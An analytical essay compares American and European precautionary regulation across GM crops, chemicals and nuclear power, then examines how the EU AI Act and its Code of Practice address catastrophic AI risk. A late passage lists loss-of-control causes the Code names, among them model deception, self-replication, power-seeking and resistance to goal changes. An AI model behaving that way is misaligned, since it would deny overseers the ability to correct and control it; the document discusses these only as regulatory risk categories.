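Hammitt and colleagues call this weak support for the flip-flop hypothesis, which seems fair. The risks that moved toward Europe outnumber those that moved away by only seven in 100. Even that difference could be partly an artifact. The team worked in the United States and could find old American rules more easily than old European ones, which would make America look stricter in the 1970s than it was. Where good European information was missing, one of the two coders tended to score a tie and the other an American lead. Their weighted averages differed by 0.10, more than the whole shift of 0.06 that the study detected, though both coders found a shift in the same direction.

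The study is good evidence against a general European habit of strictness. It is much weaker evidence about catastrophic AI risk, for two reasons.

First, every risk counts equally, so a hazard that injures a few hobbyists has the same weight as one that could kill millions. Suppose Europe was stricter about the ten worst dangers on the list, the United States was stricter about ten trivial ones, and the two were equal on the other 80. The average would be zero, even though Europe was far more cautious about catastrophe. The paper says its method can't detect such a difference. The scores also ignore how much stricter one side was, so a slightly lower speed limit counts for as much as a total ban.

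Second, the study scores each rule from the date of its enactment and does not examine whether anyone obeyed or enforced it. If European governments tend to write strong rules and apply them gently, the scores would make Europe look more precautionary than it is. Similarly, a law requiring AI developers to guard against loss of control would score +1 for every year from its enactment, even if the regulator had too few engineers to check compliance.

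### The dispute over which cases count

Vogel's book and its rival, *The Reality of Precaution*, which Wiener, Rogers, Hammitt and Peter Sand edited in 2011, reached opposite conclusions from largely compatible evidence. Fabry and Garbasso (2014), in a synthesis of the edited volume for the Jacques Delors Institute, summarize its finding as an occasional and selective use of precaution in both Europe and the United States. Where the two books studied the same risks, they mostly agree. Both find Europe stricter since 1990 on climate change, beef hormones, chemicals and genetically modified food. They disagree about mad cow disease, partly because Vogel limited his study to risks that businesses cause and so left out blood donations.

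Adam Burgess made the main objection to the random sample in a 2013 review titled *Missing the Wood for the Trees*. He accepted that the edited volume had better evidence but still sided with Vogel's approach. He thought that a few big controversies show what European precaution is about, and that much of it is symbolic politics connected with Europe's identity. Counting 100 risks equally obscures those controversies by including dozens of hazards that nobody argues about. Burgess and Vogel both suspected that weighting the risks by importance would show a larger shift in precaution toward Europe.

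Wiener and colleagues answered that the result would probably be the opposite if importance were measured by deaths and illness. Tobacco and fine-particle air pollution are arguably the two deadliest risks in either book, and the United States has been stricter than Europe about both since 1990. When they applied Vogel's restriction to risks from business, at least 80 of the 100 sampled risks qualified, and only five of those shifted completely from stricter American to stricter European regulation. On identity, they replied that a political slogan is not evidence of what governments do.

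Their reply is convincing about tobacco and air pollution, but its use of the numbers is unfair to Vogel. It compares the 5% or 6% of risks "trending toward European precaution" with the 94% or 95% that were not. The 2005 paper counted 21 risks that moved toward Europe, and the reply's figure includes only the five where the two sides fully changed places. The other 16 also support Vogel's broader claim that Europe became relatively stricter, although the 14 that moved toward America count against it.

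Burgess's argument has some merit for AI too. Catastrophic AI risk is a large public controversy, so its politics may resemble the fight over beef hormones more than the politics of a typical entry on a list of 2,878 risks. But there are few such controversies to learn from, and people remember them because they were unusual. If we study only the famous cases, we can't tell whether they reflect a general pattern or are exceptions.

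### American precaution against terrorism

The United States has been stricter than Europe on many risks. Besides those already mentioned, Wiener and Rogers name teenage drinking, highway safety and public disclosure of information about hazards. Wiener adds youth violence and terrorism. Terrorism is the most relevant here because it involves mass death, deliberate attackers and probabilities that nobody can calculate from past frequencies.

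After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American security policy became precautionary in almost every sense. Within weeks Congress widened the government's surveillance powers, and by the end of the year it had put airport screening under a new federal agency. Passengers had to show they were harmless before boarding. The White House's 2002 National Security Strategy argued that a grave enough threat justified acting first, even if the time and place of an attack remained uncertain. This is close to the second version of the precautionary principle, in which uncertainty justifies action.

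The Bush administration applied this reasoning to Iraq in 2003. It held that Saddam Hussein had to prove he had disarmed, much as the strongest version of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever poses the risk. The invaders found no stockpiles of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In risk regulation terms, the war was a false positive, and it killed a great many people and cost a great deal of money. The same president had pulled out of the Kyoto negotiations on climate change, where European governments wanted to act on an uncertain threat and he did not. Any general American preference for waiting until harm is proven therefore did not extend to terrorism.

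The contrast with Europe is real but not uniform. Britain, Spain, Italy and Poland supported the invasion, while France and Germany opposed it. Several European countries also had strict anti-terrorism laws long before 2001, because they had suffered years of domestic attacks. In the random sample, the three risks in the category of war, security and terrorism leaned toward greater European strictness, with a weighted average of +0.41. But three risks are too few to establish anything, and only the last three of the 35 years came after 2001. The scores therefore don't support the claim that America became more precautionary about terrorism, which rests on the content of its policies after the 2001 attacks.

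Vogel excludes both terrorism and blood donations from his study because he doesn't regard them as risks that business causes. Excluding terrorism is defensible if the aim is to explain how governments regulate companies. But it leaves out the clearest case of American precaution, one in which politicians feared a catastrophe rather than a defective product.

### What each account predicts for AI

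Neither Vogel nor his critics were writing about AI, so these predictions are inferred from their arguments. Both the flip-flop hypothesis and the tradition explanation imply that Europe should be stricter for now. Frontier models are commercial products, so they fall within the range of risks Vogel studied. The two accounts differ on how long the gap should last. On Vogel's view, it depends on public pressure, who holds office and the official criteria for judging risk, all of which can change. An AI accident that Americans blamed on lax oversight could lead to stricter rules in the United States, as mad cow disease did in Britain and the EU. If Europe adopted expensive rules against a danger that never appeared, it could face pressure to relax them.

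His account also suggests that new laws should follow a loss of public trust, and that they may be strictest where officials had recently told people not to worry. Strict American rules that appeared without any scandal, rise in public concern, or change of government or criteria would count against his account. So would a European position that stayed the same while all of those things changed.

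Wiener, Rogers and Hammitt would expect Europe and the United States to single out different AI risks. They give no reason to expect either to be stricter about AI as a whole. The United States might act early against a model that helps terrorists build a biological weapon, while doing little about biased hiring software. Europe might do the reverse. Their choices would depend on recent crises, the agencies responsible, the industries with money at stake and victims' ability to sue. A government could also treat misuse and loss of control quite differently.

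This account is harder to test, because almost any mixed record fits it. It would be less plausible if Europe were stricter on every serious AI risk, from privacy to loss of control, and stayed stricter through several elections. It would gain support if strictness varied more between AI risks within Europe or within the United States than it did, on average, between the two. Testing this requires comparing binding duties risk by risk and checking whether anyone enforces them, which the study of 100 risks did not attempt.

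## What happened with GM crops, chemicals and nuclear power

Vogel and his critics disagree about much of the record, but they all find that Europe has been stricter than the United States since 1990 about genetically modified (GM) food and chemicals. If a tradition of caution explains how Europe regulates, these two cases should show it most clearly. Nuclear power is a harder test of that explanation, because France and Germany made opposite choices about it. It is also the closest of the three to catastrophic AI risk, since it is the only one where people mainly fear a rare accident with enormous consequences.

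### American rules for GM crops

In June 1986 the Reagan administration published the *Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology*, which divided oversight of genetic engineering among existing agencies under existing laws. According to the Los Angeles Times' *5 Separate Agencies Remain but Review Period Speeded Up*, David Kingsbury, who headed the White House group behind it, said agencies would regulate products as products, regardless of the technique used to make them. Industry praised the rules, while critics in Congress and the environmental movement found them both too cumbersome and too lenient.

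The policy assumed that genetic engineering posed no special risks, as the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology's *Guide to U.S. Regulation of Genetically Modified Food and Agricultural Biotechnology Products* explains. It also had an economic purpose. A 1986 White House statement, held by the Reagan Library, predicted that biotechnology would become a major industrial force and called the United States the world leader in it.

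Companies still needed permission for many GM crops. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) could regulate a crop if it might act as a plant pest, or if its makers had used genetic material from one. Many early GM crops met the second condition, because engineers carried new genes into the plant with a soil bacterium that causes plant tumors. Their makers had to run field trials and could then petition USDA to deregulate the crop. USDA stopped monitoring crops once it had deregulated them. The FDA could have required formal approval of the genes and proteins added to food, but it generally presumed they were safe and held informal consultations instead. Developers don't have to submit experimental data in these consultations (Leonelli 2022, *Transatlantic Divergencies in the Regulation of Uncertain Risks*).

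American practice therefore didn't quite match the official policy. Two similar plants could be regulated differently because one developer had used the bacterium and the other hadn't. But few crops failed to reach the market. By March 2020 the USDA had approved 128 petitions for deregulation, and by June the FDA had completed consultations on 186 varieties.

The rules loosened over time. The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), the USDA agency in charge, amended them six times between 1987 and 2020 and describes several of the changes as exemptions. A complete revision in 2020 went much further. It exempted gene-edited plants if conventional breeding could have produced the same changes, and it let developers decide whether their plants qualified. APHIS would regulate other plants only if it found a plausible way for the plant to increase pest risk. Leonelli reads this as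 requiring the agency to prove danger before it can act.

Environmental and farming groups sued, and in December 2024 a federal court in California struck down the 2020 rule. USDA has returned to its earlier rules while it considers new ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026). Under the earlier rules, whether a crop is regulated depends largely on whether its developer used a plant pest, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA Seeks Input on Future Biotechnology Regulation* (2026). Approvals have continued. In March 2026, APHIS's *USDA Deregulates Corn Engineered for Insect Resistance* (2026) announced the deregulation of a Bayer corn variety that resists rootworm.

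### Europe's halt to GM approvals

Europe regulated genetic modification as a technique. A 1990 directive required each GM organism to be individually assessed for risk and approved before its release. A company applied to the authority in one country, which assessed the application, and other governments could object. If any did, the European Commission proposed a decision and national representatives voted on it. Europe did approve crops under this system at first, more than a dozen by 1998.

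Then approvals stopped, although no law required this. In June 1999 five governments (Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg) said they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labeling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. The Commission could have forced some applications through when the governments deadlocked, but it chose not to. The EU passed the new labeling and tracing rules in 2003 and approved a GM sweet corn in May 2004, the first new GM product since 1998.

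The United States, Canada and Argentina had by then complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The EU argued that it had never had a moratorium and that the applications had simply taken time. In 2006 a WTO panel rejected that defense and found that the EU had caused "undue delay", both in general and in 24 of the 27 applications it examined. The panel also ruled against bans that six member states had imposed on crops the EU had already approved, because those states had no adequate risk assessment to support them.

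Trade law allows provisional restrictions when the scientific evidence is insufficient, but the WTO panel held that the evidence on these crops was sufficient, because the EU's own scientific committees had assessed them and found no reason to ban them. This gave the six governments much less freedom to depart from the scientific committees' views than the EU's court had given politicians in the Pfizer case. The ruling was narrower than is often assumed. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe or whether Europe could require approval before sale, and it declined to say whether the precautionary principle had become a general rule of international law.

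The ruling had little effect on what European farmers grew. By June 2020 the EU had authorized 73 GM varieties for food or animal feed, mostly feed, but only one for cultivation, a maize called MON810. In 2015 it let member states ban the cultivation of approved crops without claiming that the crops were dangerous. They could cite grounds such as land use or farm policy, provided that their reasons did not conflict with the EU's safety assessment, and more than half of them imposed bans.

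European officials did not generally believe that GM crops were dangerous. In 2010 the Commission reviewed 25 years of research it had funded, in more than 130 projects, and concluded that GM organisms were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred plants. The EU kept its strict law anyway. GM crops therefore strongly support the tradition explanation's prediction that Europe legislates more strictly, but give little support to its prediction that European officials think a new technology more dangerous.

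### Why Europeans objected to GM food

*Worlds Apart?*, a 1999 article in *Science* by George Gaskell and colleagues, compared surveys carried out in Europe in 1996 and in the United States in 1997. Europeans were more hostile to GM food and crops, and more likely to believe alarming claims, such as that eating GM fruit could alter a person's genes. Americans had far more trust in food regulators. But Europeans, like Americans, largely supported the use of genetic engineering in medicines and genetic tests.

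The results fit a distrust of food and the officials responsible for it better than a general European fear of new technology, which would have extended to medicine. The European survey took place months after the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected people, so it can't show whether opinion reflected an old tradition or the recent scandal. It does show that the difference in opinion existed before approvals were halted, so the halt itself is unlikely to have caused the public's fear.

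The lack of any consumer benefit is a plausible rival explanation. The first GM crops resisted insects or tolerated weedkillers, which helped farmers and seed companies but not shoppers. Researchers who analyzed the same European survey in *Nature* in 1997 found that people would accept some risk from an application they considered useful and morally acceptable. In 1996 two British supermarket chains began to sell clearly labeled purée from GM tomatoes at a lower price than ordinary purée, and for a time it sold better. Sales collapsed during the controversy of 1998 and 1999, so the lower price won over British shoppers only while they had no particular reason to worry.

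This explanation can't account for the difference between the continents on its own, because American shoppers gained just as little and mostly did not object. It works better when combined with trust. People who get nothing from a product have no reason to tolerate even a small doubt about it, and Europeans had recently learned to doubt official assurances about food.

American officials preferred protectionism as the explanation. It may have made governments less eager to end the halt, but it is a weak explanation of why the public turned against GM food in the first place. The officials put the loss of maize exports to Europe at about $300 million a year. European maize growers faced less competition as a result, while Europe kept importing GM soybeans, which it needed for feed and could not grow in sufficient quantity. This looks like protection of farmers, but the same pattern would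 have arisen without protectionist intent, because the EU had approved the main GM soybean in 1996, before the halt, while American farmers were planting newer maize varieties that Europe had not approved. European companies were also developing GM crops, and some of the blocked applications were theirs.

### The EU's 2026 law on gene-edited plants

European law on biotechnology has since moved toward the American approach. Newer methods such as CRISPR can change a plant's own genes without adding any from an unrelated species. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that plants made this way were subject to the full GM legislation. In 2021 the Commission concluded in a study that the legislation was unfit for such plants, partly because laboratories often can't distinguish an edited plant from a natural mutant.

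On 17 June 2026 the EU adopted new rules in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026). A plant belongs to category 1 if its changes could also have occurred naturally or through conventional breeding, within limits on their size and number. Once an authority has verified this, the law treats the plant as conventional. Edited plants with more complex changes fall into category 2 and stay under the GM rules. Plants with genes from species that could not cross with them also stay under those rules. Lawmakers kept plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides out of category 1 because they were concerned that such plants, however they were bred, could affect farming, for example through resistant weeds and harm to pollinators.

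According to the European Commission, the law entered into force on 16 July 2026 and applies from 17 July 2028. Until then, edited plants remain under the old rules. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* lists the restrictions kept in the law: labels on category 1 seed, a ban on edited plants in organic farming, and a right for member states to ban the cultivation of category 2 plants.

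The regulation still says that a "precautionary and science-based approach" should guide policy. It is also meant to make European farming more competitive, and the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) promotes the regulation as a way to reduce farmers' dependence on imports. Not everyone accepts that the law is precautionary, and Ingredients Network quotes an official of the German consumer federation who accused the Commission of watering down the risk assessment.

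Category 1 rests on much the same reasoning as the American rule of 2020, which also exempted changes that conventional breeding could have made. The main difference is that a European authority must check each plant, whereas American developers could certify their own. Breakthrough Journal's *Global Shifts in Plant Biotech Regulation* (2026), which favors biotechnology, describes both sides as moving away from regulating the technique but argues that neither has gone far enough. The EU is still much stricter than the United States on GM crops. It has relaxed part of its position without giving up the precautionary principle or changing its treaties, but this took about 25 years and a new generation of products.

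### Chemicals before REACH

The United States was ahead of Europe in regulating chemicals in the 1970s. Its Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) covered both new chemicals and those already in use, while the European law of 1979 set up a procedure only for new ones. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) soon used the act to ban chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases suspected of destroying the ozone layer, as propellants in most spray cans. The ban affected nearly $3 billion of household products, and Vogel notes that the science was still quite uncertain. Almost the whole American aerosol market switched to other technologies within three years. The European Community at first refused to act, then agreed in 1980 to a 30% cut. A British expert suspected it had chosen that figure because industry could meet it easily.

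But TSCA was much weaker than it looked. It left about 62,000 existing chemicals on the market without requiring any tests. A company with a new chemical had to notify the EPA 90 days before making it, but did not have to supply a standard set of safety data. If the EPA did nothing in that time, the company could go ahead. The agency could demand tests only after showing that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that people would have substantial exposure to it, and it often needed the data from those tests to make that case.

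A court decision then made it very hard to restrict existing chemicals. In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA banned almost all products containing asbestos, which causes cancer and lung disease. Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 a federal appeals court struck down most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. TSCA required the agency to use the "least burdensome" measure that would give adequate protection. The judges held that the EPA therefore had to consider milder options, such as warning labels, and show why each was inadequate. They also objected to the cost, which for some products would have been $200 million to $300 million to save about seven lives over 13 years, or around $30 million to $40 million per life.

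The EPA did not ban another existing chemical under that part of the law until after Congress changed it. The court objected to how the agency had compared costs and alternatives. Scientific uncertainty was not the problem, since nobody in the case seriously doubted that asbestos kills people. As in the Benzene case, American officials wanted a strict rule and judges stopped them. The EU adopted a general ban on asbestos in 1999, with effect from 2005.

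### "No data, no market" and the American reform

In 2006 the EU replaced its older chemicals laws with REACH (registration, evaluation, authorization and restriction of chemicals). Its central rule is "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports more than one metric ton of a substance a year must register it with safety data, and above ten tons it must add a chemical safety report. According to Percival, this duty took effect in stages until June 2018, starting with the largest volumes and the most dangerous substances. After that date, nobody could make or import an unregistered substance above the one-ton threshold. The substances of greatest concern, such as those that cause cancer, also need authorization for each use.

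REACH requires companies to submit data on a chemical before they can sell it, whereas in the United States TSCA left the regulator to find the evidence and let chemicals stay on the market without it. REACH doesn't go as far as the strongest version of the precautionary principle, because a company can register a substance without convincing an official that it is safe. To restrict an ordinary registered chemical, European authorities still have to show that it poses an unacceptable risk. Companies have registered more than 20,000 substances, though German authorities found that many of the files lacked required data.

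Wiener questioned whether REACH represented a fundamental change, and Percival thinks he badly underestimated it. The International Risk Governance Council's *Transatlantic patterns of risk regulation* (2017), a comparison first commissioned by the European Parliament's trade committee, is closer to Wiener's view. It acknowledges that Europe's approach appears precautionary and America's risk-based, but adds that the threat of lawsuits encourages caution in the United States and that both sides still lack data on many chemicals. The report's broader finding of parity relies partly on the random sample of 100 risks, so it doesn't independently confirm that study. Percival has the better argument on the narrower question of who must produce the data. REACH made a large legal difference, even if its effect on people's health is harder to measure.

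The gap then narrowed because the United States became stricter. In 2016 Congress rewrote TSCA, with only 12 votes against in the House of Representatives. The new law removed the "least burdensome" requirement, made it easier for the EPA to order testing and required it to evaluate existing chemicals by fixed deadlines. The agency now has to judge whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk without considering cost, though it still considers cost when it decides how to address that risk. It must also make a finding about each new chemical before manufacture can begin, so companies can no longer go ahead just because the agency hasn't responded. Many chemical companies supported the reform because they faced a growing number of separate state laws and falling public confidence in their products. In 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, the only form of asbestos that American companies still imported,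 35 years after it first tried to ban asbestos.

Since 2025, both Europe and the United States have faced pressure to loosen rules. The EPA told a court in June 2025 that it would reconsider the asbestos ban, then dropped the plan within weeks. In September 2025 it proposed to judge each use of a chemical separately, instead of reaching one conclusion about the chemical as a whole, and to give more weight to workers' protective equipment. Its power to charge companies fees under the 2016 law was due to expire in September 2026, and industry saw the deadline as a chance to seek wider changes.

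In 2020 the European Commission promised to strengthen REACH. In July 2025 it instead proposed simplifying several related chemicals laws, which was estimated to save industry at least €363 million a year. Its planned revision of REACH, which by then was also largely about simplification, missed its target date of late 2025. Meanwhile, work continued on a very broad restriction of PFAS, the long-lasting "forever chemicals".

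Chemical regulation fit the tradition explanation well from 2006 to 2016, but over the full half-century it fits Vogel's flip-flop hypothesis better, because the United States started with the broader law and acted more boldly on CFCs early on. Neither explanation quite predicts what happened in 2016, when a Republican Congress and a Democratic president tightened American chemicals law with the industry's support and without a new disaster.

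### Nuclear power in the United States

GM crops and chemicals mostly involve harms that would build up gradually, whereas a nuclear accident is sudden. In 1975 a study led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen for the American nuclear regulator estimated the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. With 400 reactors in the world, that would mean one meltdown every 50 years. Five cores melted in three accidents between 1979 and 2011, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine and Fukushima in Japan. The study covered only American designs, and the three meltdowns at Fukushima had one cause, so these accidents don't strictly refute its estimate. But governments clearly had to make decisions about nuclear power when nobody knew the probability of a meltdown well.

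The United States has controlled nuclear power strictly in advance. Federal law has required a license to build and operate a commercial reactor since 1954, and for decades a company needed one permit to begin construction and another to start the finished plant. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 weakened liability for accidents by capping what the industry could owe, because companies would not build reactors without a limit. This approach is the reverse of the tradition usually attributed to the United States, which is to let companies act without permission and hold them liable for any harm afterwards.

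In March 1979 about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island melted. Little radiation escaped, and studies have not found clear health effects. New reactor orders had collapsed before the accident, which is often blamed for ending the American nuclear program. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and two in 1978, and they canceled every reactor ordered after 1973. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had forecast, interest rates had risen, and construction costs were rising uncontrollably. The accident led to new safety requirements and longer delays for plants already under construction.

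Local opposition kept the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island from ever selling electricity. The owner finished the reactor, at a cost of about $6 billion, and tested it at low power, but the county and state refused to take part in an evacuation plan. The American system let opponents intervene in many places, including licensing hearings, courts and local governments. The result was very cautious, even though the country never decided to abandon nuclear power.

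### France and Germany

France began its large nuclear program in 1974, after the 1973 oil crisis. Pierre Messmer's government adopted it without a parliamentary vote, and the state electricity company built a few standard designs repeatedly. France had little oil, gas or cheap coal. OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* treats France's wish for energy independence as a kind of precaution against losing its supply. Nuclear power's share of French electricity rose from under 10% to about three-quarters by 1990. France kept building after Chernobyl, while Italy voted against nuclear power and closed its last reactors.

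West Germany had also built reactors, but large protests began in the mid-1970s and helped to create the Green party. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens agreed in 2000 to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in late 2010. A few months later, after the Fukushima accident, it closed eight of the 17 reactors immediately and set 2022 as the deadline for closing the rest. The energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine delayed the last three closures until 15 April 2023.

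The physical safety of German reactors had not changed between Merkel's two decisions. An ethics commission she appointed in 2011 argued that Fukushima had changed how people should see the risk, because a major accident had happened in a technically advanced country. Some members held that no benefit could justify such a catastrophe, while others were willing to compare the risks of nuclear power with those of other energy sources. Both groups supported ending nuclear power because they thought Germany had safer alternatives.

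The approximate figures for the end of 2024 show how widely European countries differ:

| Country | Operating reactors | Share of electricity | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 94 | 19% | expanding since 2024 |
| France | 57 | 67% | plans at least six new reactors |
| Belgium | 5 | 42% | repealed its exit law in 2025 |
| Sweden | 6 | 30% | voted for an exit in 1980, now wants new reactors |
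| Spain | 7 | 20% | agreed in 2019 to close all by 2035 |
| Germany | 0 | 0% (22% in 2010) | completed its exit in 2023 |
| Austria | 0 | 0% | built one reactor, rejected it by referendum in 1978 |
| Poland | 0 | 0% | preparing to build its first |

Nuclear power's share of electricity ranges from none to two-thirds within Europe, and the United States is in the lower half of that range. We can predict almost nothing about a country's nuclear policy from the fact that it is European. France and Germany have been bound by the same treaty commitment to precaution since 1993, have similar incomes and share a border. Their different choices must be due to things they don't share, such as fuel supplies, party systems and the power of the central state.

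The EU treaties let each member choose its own energy sources, so France and Germany never had to agree on nuclear power. Where the EU legislates for all members, as on chemicals, governments settle such differences through bargaining, and the resulting law may be stricter or looser than most of them would have chosen alone. Anyone predicting what "Europe" will do about another catastrophic risk therefore has to specify whether national governments or the EU will decide, and which governments have the votes to block a decision.

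### Recent reversals and the two claims to precaution

Policy is now moving toward nuclear power in much of Europe and in the United States. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original cost. In 2024 Congress passed a law to speed up licensing, and two senators voted against it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the nuclear regulator to decide on new reactors within 18 months and set a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050. He also told the regulator to reconsider the cautious assumption, used by American nuclear regulators for decades, that every dose of radiation carries some risk. OSHA relied on a similar assumption about carcinogens in the Benzene case.

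In 2015 France set a target of reducing nuclear power to half of its electricity, but it dropped the target in 2023. Germany has not reopened any reactors, but in 2025 its new government stopped resisting French efforts to have EU law treat nuclear power on equal terms with renewable energy. Climate policy, gas prices and growing demand for electricity were three of the main reasons for these changes, and they affected countries on both sides of the Atlantic, whatever their regulatory traditions.

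Both supporters and opponents of nuclear power can claim to be precautionary. The OECD chapter sets out the opponents' case from the early 1990s: an accident could be so bad, and the long-term effects of radioactive waste so hard to know, that no benefit could justify the risk. Supporters answer that rejecting nuclear power also carries a risk, because it can mean burning more fossil fuel. The OECD chapter leans toward the supporters, suggesting that climate change is a far greater danger than any single plant and that a precautionary policy might now favor nuclear power.

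Germany provides some evidence for the supporters' claim. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the German closures caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly because coal plants ran more and polluted the air. The figure depends on a model of what would have happened without the closures, and it covers only the first years of the exit, before renewable energy had grown to its present size. A United Nations forum estimated in 2005 that Chernobyl, the worst nuclear accident, might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to it. If both estimates are roughly right, four years of closures killed more people than Chernobyl will in that group. Opponents can reply that such comparisons leave out the possibility of an even worse accident and the land that people had to abandon.

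Nassim Taleb and colleagues, whose 2014 paper the OECD chapter quotes, try to settle such disputes by reserving the precautionary principle for threats of total ruin. They apply it to GM crops, because a harmful gene could in theory spread across the world, but not to individual nuclear plants, because even a terrible accident stays local. By that rule, Germany has been too cautious about nuclear power and the United States not cautious enough about GM crops. Most biologists reject their view of GM crops, so the rule still depends on a disputed judgment about which technologies could cause ruin.

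The EU has faced the same dispute in court. In 2022 the Commission classified some nuclear investments as environmentally sustainable, and Austria sued, arguing among other things that this violated the precautionary principle. The EU's General Court dismissed the case in September 2025. It accepted that nuclear power could help to limit climate change, and it found Austria's argument about the effect of droughts and extreme weather on reactors too speculative. Both sides had appealed to uncertain future harms, the Commission to those from climate change and Austria to those from reactors, and the treaty's commitment to precaution did not determine which side was right.

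## How European governments treat catastrophic AI risk

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable AI models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, including loss of control. These binding duties match the first prediction of the tradition explanation. But the European Commission's original proposal contained no such duties, and European officials' interest in catastrophic AI risk has risen and fallen several times since.

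### From product safety to frontier models

The European Commission modeled its April 2021 proposal on product-safety law and would have regulated AI according to its use. The proposal would have banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities. Companies selling systems for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, would have had to manage the risks, document the system and let people oversee it. Companies selling spam filters would have had almost no obligations.

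This works for harms tied to a particular use. But a general-purpose model can draft letters, write software and explain how viruses spread, so officials can't judge it by a single purpose. Under the 2021 proposal, a company selling such a model as a writing assistant would have had no duty to check whether it could also help someone build a biological weapon.

Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, describes how lawmakers closed this gap. Uuk has a stake in this account because he works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme AI risks and pressed for the change. The institute and others warned about general-purpose models in a public consultation in August 2021. That November the Slovenian government, which was chairing the Council of the EU, suggested treating these models separately, and the French government developed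 the idea in 2022. National governments agreed on some duties late that year, around the time ChatGPT appeared. The European Parliament added tiered rules in June 2023, and negotiators settled the final version in December.

In the last weeks of the talks on the EU's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy, the EU's three largest economies, opposed the part of the law that deals with catastrophe. They tried unsuccessfully to replace its binding duties with codes of conduct. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were building their own models, and the governments feared that strict rules would hold such companies back.

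Europe's product-safety institutions help explain why its legislature already had an AI bill to amend when ChatGPT was released. They don't explain why the bill came to cover catastrophic risk, because the Commission followed its usual practice in drafting the bill and left that risk out. Lawmakers added it after ChatGPT and warnings from AI researchers had changed the politics. This sequence fits Vogel's account better than the explanation based on tradition.

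### The compute threshold

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, inform the companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers have lighter duties. Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. The term covers serious threats to public health, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, so it is broader than catastrophic risk. The preamble mentions chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, models that copy themselves, and problems with controlling models.

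The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. For language models, a common approximation is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments in its training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. Training it on twice as much text takes 1.2 × 10^25, which is above it.

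A developer whose model exceeds the computing-power threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. The developer can argue that the model is nonetheless not dangerous, but it bears the burden of proof. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as dangerous. It needs this authority because computing power is a crude measure of danger, and developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount.

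Developers of models in this category must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, published in July 2025 after nearly a thousand stakeholders took part in drafting it. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still show that it complies with the Act. More than 20 companies signed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers catastrophic risk.

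That chapter names four risks that signatories must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The possible causes it lists for loss of control include deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changes in the model's goals.

A signatory works out how its model could cause each harm, tests for the relevant abilities and tendencies, and compares the results with risk levels it has defined in advance. If the risk is unacceptable under its own criteria, the company must add safeguards or hold the model back. It sends a report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, but doesn't need the office's approval to release the model. The arrangement is therefore more like REACH, under which companies must supply data to sell a chemical, than like the approval of medicines.

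The AI Act does not invoke the precautionary principle. Its legal bases are the treaty articles on the single market and data protection, not the environmental article that contains the principle. But European courts have applied precaution well beyond the environment, as in the Pfizer case, so judges might still use it to interpret the Act. The Code does mention the principle, in the introduction to its safety chapter. Signatories recognize that the principle is important for systemic risks that science can't yet fully assess, and they agree to consider trends in AI research when they identify risks. This is the mildest version of precaution, since it gives companies a reason to look ahead but doesn't require them to prove that a model is safe.

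### What the Omnibus delayed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the AI Act through an "omnibus", a package meant to simplify existing legislation. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the changes took effect on 27 July 2026. They postponed the rules for high-risk uses but left the timetable for frontier models alone:

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
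|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| Deadline for models already on sale before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | unchanged |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside products that already need safety checks | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

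The Omnibus also added a ban, effective December 2026, on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or sexual images of children.

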